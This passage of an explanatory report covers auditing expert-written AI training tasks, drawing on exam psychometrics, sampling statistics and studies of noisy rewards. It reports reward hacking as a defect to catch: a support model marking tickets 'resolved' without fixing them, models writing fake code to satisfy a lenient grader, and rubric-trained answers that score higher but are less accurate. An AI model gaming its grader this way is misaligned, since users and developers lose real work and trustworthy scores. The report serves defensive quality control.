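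Trial questions take up a lot of candidates' time. Yaneva, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Item Survival for Multiple Choice Questions in a High-stakes Medical Exam*, report about 40 of them in each nine-hour exam. The Sheriff of Sodium, a blogger and frequent critic of NBME, defends the practice in *Why does the USMLE use experimental items?* (2020) but doubts that the exam needs so many, since they make up as much as a quarter of some versions. The American social work exam has 20 unscored questions alongside 150 scored ones, according to ASWB's *The science of measuring competence fairly*.

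The blueprint would be the easiest part for a data company to copy. For the 500 contract tasks, it might specify 60 on liability, 40 on data protection and so on. Without a blueprint, authors who are required to write tasks that models fail will tend to write about whatever current models get wrong, and the batch may leave out most of the work commercial lawyers do.

### Rules for writers

Test developers teach question writing as a separate skill. The field's general reference is the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, which three American professional associations publish and last revised in 2014. Under the Standards, validity depends on evidence that supports a particular use of the scores, so a test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Haladyna and colleagues reviewed textbooks and research in 2002 and compiled 31 principles for the questions themselves.

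Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues' *NBME Item-Writing Guide* (2021) includes a test of whether an expert can answer a question with the answer options covered. "Which of the following is true about pseudogout?" fails because nobody can tell what is being asked without seeing the options. A similar test would work for rubrics. A lawyer who reads only the prompt for the contract task should be able to guess most of the criteria.

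The guide sorts writing flaws into two types. Some make a question harder for reasons unrelated to the subject, such as long options, negative phrasing or vague words like "usually". Others give clues to people who are good at taking tests. In one example about local anaesthetics, a candidate who knows no pharmacology can find the right answer by choosing the option that has most in common with the others, because the writer made the wrong options by varying the right one.

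Clues raise the scores of bad responses, and they are probably more harmful in training than in an exam. An exam candidate might gain a few points from them, but a model rewarded for following a clue over thousands of tasks will learn to look for it.

People can interpret even plain words differently. *Barriers and facilitators to writing quality items for medical school assessments* (Karthikeyan, O'Connor and Hu, 2019) cites a survey of 70 British medical examiners in which 51 took "always" to mean 100% of the time, but three took it to mean 80%. A rubric author who writes "usually cites the relevant clause" can't expect every grader to read it the same way.

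### Do the flaws matter?

Flaws are common in exam questions written by medical teachers, though estimates vary widely. *The Prevalence of Item Construction Flaws in Medical School Examinations* (2017) found them in about one question in five at one large school, mostly because the wrong options were poor. These estimates aren't comparable with the defect rates earlier in this report, because a question can break a writing rule and still have one correct answer.

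In *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students*, Downing (2005) tested whether such flaws change results. Three raters who hadn't seen the students' answers checked 219 questions from four medical school exams against Haladyna's principles and found flaws in 46%. Downing then calculated how many students would have passed on the flawed questions alone, and how many on the rest.

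| Exam | Flawed questions | Students passing on sound questions | Students passing on flawed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 94% | 89% |
| B | 65% | 94% | 92% |
| C | 52% | 85% | 50% |
| D | 36% | 72% | 73% |

Across 749 sets of results, 102 students passed on the sound questions but failed on the flawed ones, while only 30 did the reverse. Downing concludes that flaws alone may have wrongly failed as many as 10–15% of students. This is probably too high. With short tests, some students will pass one and fail the other by chance, in either direction, so the net difference of 72, or about 10%, is a better guide. Of those 72, 62 came from exam C, where the flawed questions may also have covered harder material. The study is good evidence that badly written questions can shift a pass rate a great deal, but not that they usually do.

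The flaws barely affected the exams' reliability, meaning how consistently the questions ranked students. In three of the four exams, the flawed questions were slightly more reliable than the sound ones after an adjustment for length. Random errors lower reliability, but these flaws could disadvantage the same students repeatedly. A data company would face the same problem if it judged its tasks by how consistently they ranked models.

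Training writers seems to help. *Effectiveness of longitudinal faculty development programs on MCQs items writing skills* (Abdulghani, Irshad and colleagues, 2017) followed 2,207 questions by 58 teachers at a Saudi medical school that ran one-day workshops twice a year. The share of questions with flaws fell from 8.5% to 5.9% and then 3.0% over three academic years. The wrong options also became more tempting. By the published counts, the share of wrong options that fewer than 5% of students chose fell from 58% to 44%. The study had no comparison group, and an exam committee was also reviewing the questions, so the workshops may not explain all of the improvement.

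Karthikeyan and colleagues describe a comparison of 555 questions from three American schools, in which questions by writers with NBME training scored higher than questions by writers without it. The raters had NBME training themselves, so they may have favoured a familiar style. In another study covered by the review, raters who didn't know when each exam was written gave higher scores to the two written after guidelines and committee review were introduced.

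These results support giving expert authors a short course and a checklist before their first paid task. They don't show that training would prevent more serious defects, such as a wrong sign in a derivation, because the studies mostly measured how well questions followed the rules.

### Difficulty and discrimination

After a trial, exam boards calculate two figures for each question. Difficulty is the share of candidates who answer correctly, so a higher figure means an easier question. Discrimination measures whether strong candidates do better on the question than weak ones. The simplest version ranks candidates by total score, splits them in half and takes

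discrimination = share of the strong half who match the key − share of the weak half who match it.

If 80% of the strong half and 40% of the weak half match the key, discrimination is +0.4. If 20% of the strong half and 60% of the weak half match it, discrimination is −0.4, and the key is suspect. The mislabelled geometry problem from Anthropic's training could produce this negative result if weaker models made the mistake that gives 48, the keyed answer, and stronger models answered 24.

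Billings and colleagues also look at which wrong answers people choose. The table shows three of their examples, comparing the top and bottom quarters of test-takers.

| Likely diagnosis | Matched the key: top, bottom | Chose the most popular other answer: top, bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Good question | 90%, 60% | 3%, 25% |
| Wrong key | 1%, 6% | 91%, 51% |
| Possibly two correct answers | 50%, 21% | 44%, 20% |

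In the second example, the groups differ by only −0.05 because hardly anyone chose the key's answer. But 91% of the best test-takers chose the same other answer, which is evidence that the key is wrong.

Small groups can produce a bad discrimination figure by luck. If each half contains ten models, and each model has a 40% chance of matching the key, the discrimination will be −0.4 or worse about 5% of the time. With 100 candidates in each half, as in the smallest USMLE trial, this would almost never happen.

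In 2009, the USMLE's rules generally required that 30% to 97% of candidates answer a question correctly and that its discrimination be positive. Yaneva and colleagues examined 2,959 questions that failed similar rules and found that 78% were too easy or too hard, while the other 22% had zero or negative discrimination. The researchers cite advice to try out at least twice as many questions as an exam needs, which allows for half of the questions to fail even though trained experts wrote them and a committee approved them.

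A question's trial results are also hard to predict from its text. Yaneva and colleagues trained software to do this, but its predictions correlated only 0.26 with difficulty and 0.17 with discrimination. The software is several years old, and a current model might do better, but reading a question still can't fully replace a trial.

The model-failure filter does almost the opposite of this screening. If every model fails a task, its discrimination is zero whether the task is hard or broken. A trial is more informative if it includes models of very different strengths and a few human experts.

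Even a simple difficulty check can find errors in old exams. McGee, Smith and Cabrera (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice statistics questions from three exams, then rechecked every question that at most one model answered correctly. They found wrong answer keys for two of the 25 questions from a 2011 high-school exam, and none in the other two exams. The other rechecked questions were hard, depended on an image, or needed a result from an earlier question that the models hadn't seen.

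### Models as exam candidates

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, applied exam statistics to AI on a larger scale. They collected the answers of 40 to 91 models to each of nine benchmarks and looked for questions with unusual patterns of success. Their starting point was the common practice of summarising a model's ability in one total score. If that is justified, the chance that a model with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *z* correctly is

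1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − z))).

The Rasch model, a standard tool in testing, implies that a better AI model has a better chance on every question, so AI models that get one question right should also tend to get any other right. Truong and colleagues calculated each question's average correlation with all the others and sent the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark to reviewers. The reviewers included two medical professionals for the medical questions and a native speaker for the Thai ones.

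Reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) on the benchmark with the highest rate of the nine. One question defined a parsimonious statistical model as one with too many variables, when it means one with as few as possible. Another, from a test for stereotyping, asked for a story about a "bird", meaning a woman, and the grader gave better scores to models that misunderstood and wrote about actual birds.

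In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the reviewer found 16 faulty questions that an earlier clean-up by Vendrow and colleagues had missed. The earlier team had looked only for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, while Truong and colleagues also counted grading faults, such as a grader accepting "$7" but not "$7.00" for the cost of some ice cream.

The 16 new faults are weak evidence for the method. Truong and colleagues separately checked the first 100 GSM8K questions and found that about 30% were faulty, nearly all because of the grader. At that rate, 50 questions chosen at random would contain about 14 grading faults. The 88 questions that the earlier team had already marked as faulty provide better evidence. For the same amount of checking, using the correlations turned up more of them than using simpler measures did.

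The method worked better with more models and with models from more companies. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. A large developer could run that many on a batch of short questions, but running them on tasks that take an agent several hours would be much more expensive.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Models are poor substitutes for human candidates because they share so many mistakes. For *n* models whose results on a task have an average correlation of *r*, beyond what their general ability explains, the number of independent opinions is about

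n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the correlation between models, *r*, is 0.2, 80 models are worth about five independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation can't raise that above five. If nearly all the models make the same mistake as the task's author, the task will look excellent despite the error.

The statistics also depend on the other tasks in the batch. If all but one of the contract rubrics reward padding, the models that pad will have the highest totals and count as strong. They will do worse on the one good rubric, so it will look defective. A company can reduce this risk by ranking the models on a separate set of tasks that it has checked thoroughly. Sound specialised tasks can also look suspicious, because a model that is good at law may be poor at the arithmetic in most of the other tasks.

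Open-ended tasks have no answer options to compare, and Truong and colleagues leave free-response scoring to future work. But a company could treat each criterion in a rubric as a small exam question. Suppose a rubric for contract memos includes a two-page limit, and lawyers rank 40 memos without seeing the rubric. If 10 of the best 20 memos and 16 of the worst 20 meet the limit, its discrimination is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the lawyer who wrote the rubric should reconsider the limit. She shouldn't delete a criterion just because few memos meet it, since catching the cap in clause 12 may be both rare and essential.

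Data companies also need far more tasks from each author. A USMLE writer produces about one question a week, and the exam can use each question for years. The program gave about 140,000 exams in 2008, which spreads the cost of careful development over many candidates. If eight lawyers discussed each of the 500 contract tasks for 15 minutes, it would take 1,000 hours of their time and cost $100,000 at $100 an hour. Discussing only the first 50 would cost $10,000 and could still expose mistakes in the instructions before other authors repeated them.

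Exam writers have begun using AI to produce questions faster, with mixed results. *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* reports that AI-drafted questions, after human editing, were about as difficult as teachers' own but worse at separating strong candidates from weak ones. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions* reports no significant difference from human-written questions, but the test had only 48 questions, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The first result suggests that companies that accept tasks based on pass rate alone could end up with tasks that are poor at separating strong models from weak ones.

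Licensing exams and AI training tasks differ most in purpose. A licensing exam needs questions that separate competent candidates from incompetent ones. The Sheriff of Sodium gives an invented example of a question that 73% of candidates answer correctly. It mainly separates excellent candidates from good ones, so it is a poor choice for the exam. A training task has to separate good and bad attempts by the same model. It can do this even if every model in a trial has the same pass rate, which would make its discrimination between models zero. A developer that applied the exam's rules strictly would throw away useful tasks.

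Training also changes the model, so trial results go out of date quickly. Billings and colleagues recommend watching for large changes in a question's difficulty over the years, which may mean that candidates have seen it in advance or that the medicine has changed. Developers could do the same during a training run. If the model gets better at contract tasks in general but worse at one of them, they should recheck that task's answer key or rubric. If its pass rate jumps on one task but not on similar ones, they should check whether it has found a way to cheat.

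By then, the model may already have learned from the defect. Exam trials avoid this because answers to the trial questions aren't scored and don't affect anyone's result. Developers can get the same protection by having models attempt new tasks without training on those attempts, and holding back any task with suspicious results until an expert has checked it.

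## How is a batch audited before it enters training?

A developer can hold new tasks back until an expert has checked them, but it can rarely afford to check every one. Suppose it has bought 2,000 tasks that the data company has already reviewed. The developer can audit a random sample to estimate how many are defective. It can also separately check the tasks with odd results, which finds more defects for the same money than random sampling does.

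### The random sample

Suppose experts check 60 tasks drawn at random and find nothing wrong. If a share *p* of the batch is defective, the chance that all 60 are sound is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%.

So a batch with 97 defective tasks would still produce a clean sample about one time in 20. The buyer can say with 95% confidence only that the defect rate is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks checked gives nearly the same limit. By the same rule, the buyer needs about 3/0.02 = 150 clean tasks to rule out a rate of 2%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports no mistakes in 100 decisions by a grading model and puts the model's error rate at no more than 3%.

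| Defect rate to rule out | Clean tasks needed | Chance that a batch with 1% defects passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 75% |
| 5% | 59 | 55% |
| 2% | 149 | 22% |
| 1% | 299 | 5% |

As the last column shows, a very good batch, with defects in only 1% of tasks, will fail the 59-task test almost half the time. A fairer rule is to check 124 tasks and accept the batch if no more than two are defective. That gives the same protection against a 5% defect rate, and the good batch passes 87% of the time.

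The arithmetic assumes auditors catch every defect in the tasks they check. If they catch only 70%, a clean sample of 60 is consistent with a defect rate of up to 7%. It also assumes the buyer draws the sample from the whole batch. Sixty tasks from the first week's delivery, or from a folder the seller picked, are weak evidence of the quality of the rest.

The buyer will probably find some defects in difficult expert-written tasks. If 12 of the 60 sampled tasks are defective, the best estimate for the batch is 20%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 32%, or roughly 240 to 640 tasks. Even the low end of that range is reason enough to examine the batch further before training on it.

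### The targeted check

Random sampling is a slow way to find defects. At a defect rate of 5%, an expert has to check 20 tasks on average to find one. A buyer can find them faster by running models on the whole batch and sending experts the tasks with suspicious results, including any that do little to separate strong models from weak ones.

*A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of IslamicTurathBench, a public benchmark of 3,465 questions on classical Islamic scholarship. A researcher had drafted the questions with a language model's help, and professors had reviewed them. The team then flagged questions on which two leading models both scored badly, questions on which two grading models gave very different scores, and reading questions that did not match their source passage. This produced 525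 flags on 462 questions. Experts rechecked all 462, corrected 112 and left the other 350 unchanged. They reworded 82 questions and revised 78 reference answers, often both for the same question.

The experts corrected 112 of the flagged questions, or about 24%. The benchmark's overall defect rate is unknown, because the team chose those questions for looking suspicious and this audit didn't cover the other 3,003. The corrections come to 3.2% of the whole set, but the unaudited questions may also have defects. The experts corrected 7.3% of the open-ended questions and 1.1% of the multiple-choice ones. The multiple-choice questions may have been better, but two of the three warning signs could not apply to them because they had no source passage and a program graded them.

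Another 2026 paper, *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues), tested 21 models on 380 multiple-choice bioengineering questions written by researchers in the field. The team took the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly (three at most) and 20 that every model answered correctly, shuffled them together, and sent them to experts from 17 research groups, who didn't know which were which.

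| | Keep | Revise | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions that nearly all models missed | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| 20 questions that all models answered correctly | 15 | 5 | 0 |

Reviewers blamed many of the near-universal failures on ambiguous wording, unclear superlatives such as "least important", or more than one defensible answer. The team left all 21 faulty questions out of its reported scores.

An audit of failures would have missed the five faulty questions in the bottom row. In training, it is even more important to check tasks that models pass, because a lenient grader can pass attempts that should fail. Auriel W, the practitioner cited earlier for criticizing outsiders' rubrics, gives the example of a customer-support environment that rewards the model when a ticket's status changes to "resolved". The model learns to mark tickets as resolved without solving the customer's problem. The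 pass rate rises, and the failed attempts don't reveal the fault. For tasks that models pass, the auditor should read the passing attempts as well as the task itself.

A buyer can get a fair estimate of a batch's defect rate by pairing a targeted check with a random one. Suppose the buyer flags 300 of the 2,000 tasks and experts find defects in 90 of them. The experts also check a random 100 of the 1,700 unflagged tasks and find five defective. Five per cent of 1,700 is 85, so the batch has about 175 defective tasks, or 9%. With only 100 unflagged tasks checked, the true figure could plausibly be from 6% to 14%.

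It is a mistake to pool a random sample with a high-risk one when estimating how many items in a batch are defective. For *VIRA-Bench*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had experts check 360 model-written questions about tutoring videos, of which 300 were drawn at random across question types and 60 were chosen as high-risk. Twelve of the random questions (4%) and eight of the high-risk ones (13%) needed revision or removal. The team pooled the two groups, counted only the four removals, and concluded that fewer than 37 of its 1,322 questions were likely to be defective. At the random sample's 4% rate, about 39 of the 966 questions that the experts didn't check would need at least a revision.

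### Estimating what the auditors missed

Auditors miss things too, and a buyer can estimate how many by having two of them check the same tasks separately. Suppose each checks the same 200 randomly chosen tasks. One finds 30 defective tasks, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first auditor caught 18 of the second's 24, or 75%. If 75% is also the share of all defective tasks that the first auditor caught, the total is 30/0.75, or 40. In general,

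total = (first auditor's count × second auditor's count) / number in common.

Together the auditors found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 of an estimated 40 defective tasks, so about four remain unfound. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Forty defective tasks in a sample of 200 is 20%, which suggests about 400 in the whole batch. The estimate of four is rough, since chance alone could put it anywhere from one to about 14. Before counting, someone also has to settle false alarms and check that both auditors found the same fault in each of the 18 tasks they both flagged.

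The larger risk is that the formula, like the earlier estimates of reviewers' accuracy, assumes that the two auditors' misses are independent. Suppose the 200 tasks contain another 20 defects, each an unstated convention that both auditors take for granted. Neither auditor notices them, so the three counts don't change and the formula still gives 40, but the real total is 60 and the auditors have missed 24. The formula can also give too high a total if one auditor concentrates on the files and the other on the mathematics, because they will find fewer defects in common. An overlap of nine would double the estimate to 80. Auditors are more likely to miss the same defects, so it's sensible to treat the estimate as a minimum.

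### Do defects spoil training?

How much to spend on an audit depends on how much harm the remaining defects would do, which people who have studied the question disagree about. Auriel W writes that researchers don't want broken environments "because they will make our models worse", and that sometimes a training run is ruined and the team has to discard the tasks. In one example, a mock sales database returns old records. The model responds sensibly to those records, gets a low score, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. This account is based on a practitioner's experience, without measurements, and mostly concerns unreliable software and badly designed rewards rather than wrong answer keys.

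In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) make the best case for tolerating some errors. They trained a small model on simple Python problems and randomly reversed the pass/fail results for whole groups of attempts. With 20% of the groups reversed, the model scored within a point of one trained on correct results. It lost about two points with 30% reversed, and its score dropped substantially at 40% and above.

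The weighting formula in the first section explains why. Reversing every result in a group flips the sign of every weight. If this happens to a share *p* of groups, the average push on the model is 1 − 2*p* times what it would be with correct results, before the software's usual limits on each update. At 20%, the push is 0.6 times as strong but still in the right direction. The finding calls for some caution because the margin of error at 20% allows a loss of almost three points, and all three researchers work at Handshake AI, which sells training data.

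A more important limitation is that the software chose which rewards to reverse afresh each time the model attempted a problem. A problem with a wrong reward in one round would usually have a correct one in the next, whereas a wrong answer key stays wrong in every round. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also found that accuracy in mathematics fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, and that having just 10% of keys wrong lowered it by 1.5 points. In earlier work, models seemed to learn almost as well from a set of answers that were supposedly all wrong, but at least 16% of those answers turned out to be correct. The wrong keys in these tests were the model's own mistakes, which it could easily repeat, so an author's mistyped digit would probably do less harm.

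The same paper also has the most relevant experiment on human mistakes, using tasks that turn a question in ordinary English into a database query. The researchers checked 600 training tasks and corrected 372 (62%). Five models trained on the original tasks were 5.7–12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. This is good evidence that fixing people's errors is worthwhile, although hopefully few batches contain so many.

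Lenient graders can do far more damage, or almost none. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a grader that wrongly accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a correct grader, because the model learned to write fake code with an invented result. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, since a model can start with "Certainly" and still do the sum. Such a word can be rare in responses at the start of training and still ruin the model by the end, so a low error rate on early attempts is only weak evidence that a grader is safe to use.

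Leniency that a model can't learn to exploit is much less serious. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which weak tests for Python problems raised the training score by about eight points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged.

Missing rubric criteria may be the hardest defect to notice from scores. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions. Even with a strong grading model, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges that didn't see it preferred the version from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same pattern in medical consultations. Without the rubric, one judge preferred the earlier version's answer in about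 two pairs out of three, and another did in nearly all. These judges were language models, which have their own preferences, but judges from different companies agreed.

So the two views mostly concern different defects. Training seems to tolerate scattered, changing errors fairly well and fixed errors in answer keys less well, and it can go badly wrong when many tasks reward the same bad habit. A buyer with limited time should look hardest for tasks that reward a shared bad habit, even if wrong answer keys are more common. Most of these experiments used small models on narrow subjects, so the effects may be larger or smaller in a leading developer's training run.

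### Does the audit pay for itself?

At the prices that Barber and Denain report, mostly $200 to $2,000 per task, the batch cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Mechanize estimates that computing costs $2,400 per task, which adds another $4.8 million. Mechanize has a commercial reason to argue that buying cheap tasks wastes money, and the real figure must vary a great deal with the length of the attempts. If checking a task takes an expert four hours at $100 an hour, auditing a sample of 60 costs $24,000, or half a percent of the estimated computing bill, so the audit looks cheap even if that estimate is only roughly right.

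Checking all 2,000 tasks would cost $800,000. If a defect does nothing worse than waste the computing spent on its task, a $400 check pays for itself only when at least one task in six is defective. The cost of finding each defect depends heavily on where the experts look:

| Tasks checked | Share defective | Cost per defect found |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from a fairly good batch | 5% | $8,000 |
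| Flagged, at IslamicTurathBench's yield | 24% | $1,667 |
| Flagged, at the yield among BioEVAL's hardest questions | 80% | $500 |

On these figures, a random sample is worth auditing for what it reveals about the batch, and a targeted check is worth doing for the defects it removes. The calculation understates the value of both if a defect teaches the model something harmful, because the loss then exceeds the computing used on one task.

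It can make sense to discard the cheapest flagged tasks without investigating them, since checking a $200 task costs twice as much as throwing it away. The buyer shouldn't discard every flagged task this way, because many are hard but sound.

### Repair, discard or return

Once an auditor confirms a defect, repair is usually the best choice if the correction is small and a second expert agrees with it. For the database tasks, one researcher proposed each correction and another verified it, repeating this until it passed. A third researcher joined when they disagreed, which happened only twice. In IslamicTurathBench, the experts repaired all 112 questions instead of deleting any.

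A repaired task needs checking again, because repairs create new defects. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of coding tasks in which a language model wrote replacements for weak tests. In 61.9% of cases, the new tests were defective because they rejected the solution already known to be correct. The automatic checks described earlier would catch this defect. Auditors can also focus repairs where they would prevent the most errors. In the experiment with weak Python tests, fixing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrongful acceptances.

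An alternative to repairing a rubric's defects is to make them harder to exploit. One method randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing rubrics before training, but treats the two approaches as complementary. Leaving out criteria at random can't supply one that the writer forgot, so an expert still has to fix a rubric that never mentions accuracy.

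The buyer should discard a task if experts can't settle the answer in a reasonable time, or if the repaired version would no longer test anything useful. BioEVAL's reviewers recommended discarding only two questions. Returning a task makes sense when only the author knows what it was meant to test, or when the contract requires the seller to replace defective work for free. It also lets the author learn from the mistake. But authors have a stake in being right, so somebody else should approve the new version.

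If an author's estimated defect rate is well above the average, the buyer should check everything that author wrote. Checking 20 tasks at $400 each costs $8,000. If a defect came from the project's instructions, the buyer should look for it in every author's work. In the contract project, for example, if one rubric gives a point for every risk listed, the buyer should search all 500 rubrics for the same criterion, which a program or a language model could do in minutes.

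### Defects that appear during training

Some defects appear only once a model has learned to exploit them. Mahmoud and colleagues had three stronger models recheck a sample of responses every 25 training steps. They measured how often all three disagreed with the training grader on criteria it had just begun to mark as met. With a weak grader on medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% while the training score kept rising. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A developer can run the same comparison on a few hundred prompts and should investigate when the training score and the stronger models' score diverge.

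Auriel W also recommends reading the model's attempts regularly and removing those in which the software failed, so that they don't affect the model. If the environment fails in more than 5% of attempts, the developer should fix it before doing anything else. The 5% threshold is a rule of thumb, not an experimental result.

Removing a bad task halfway through a run may not remove what the model learned from it. Gupta and Joshi describe a test on Egashira and colleagues' models in which correct rewards at every tenth step were enough to keep a model improving when it would otherwise have stopped. Preventing a collapse took correct rewards at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger word. If an exploited defect has already changed the model's behaviour, the developer may do better to return to a copy saved before the change and train again without the task. That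 means paying for part of the computing twice, which is another reason to find the defect before the run begins.
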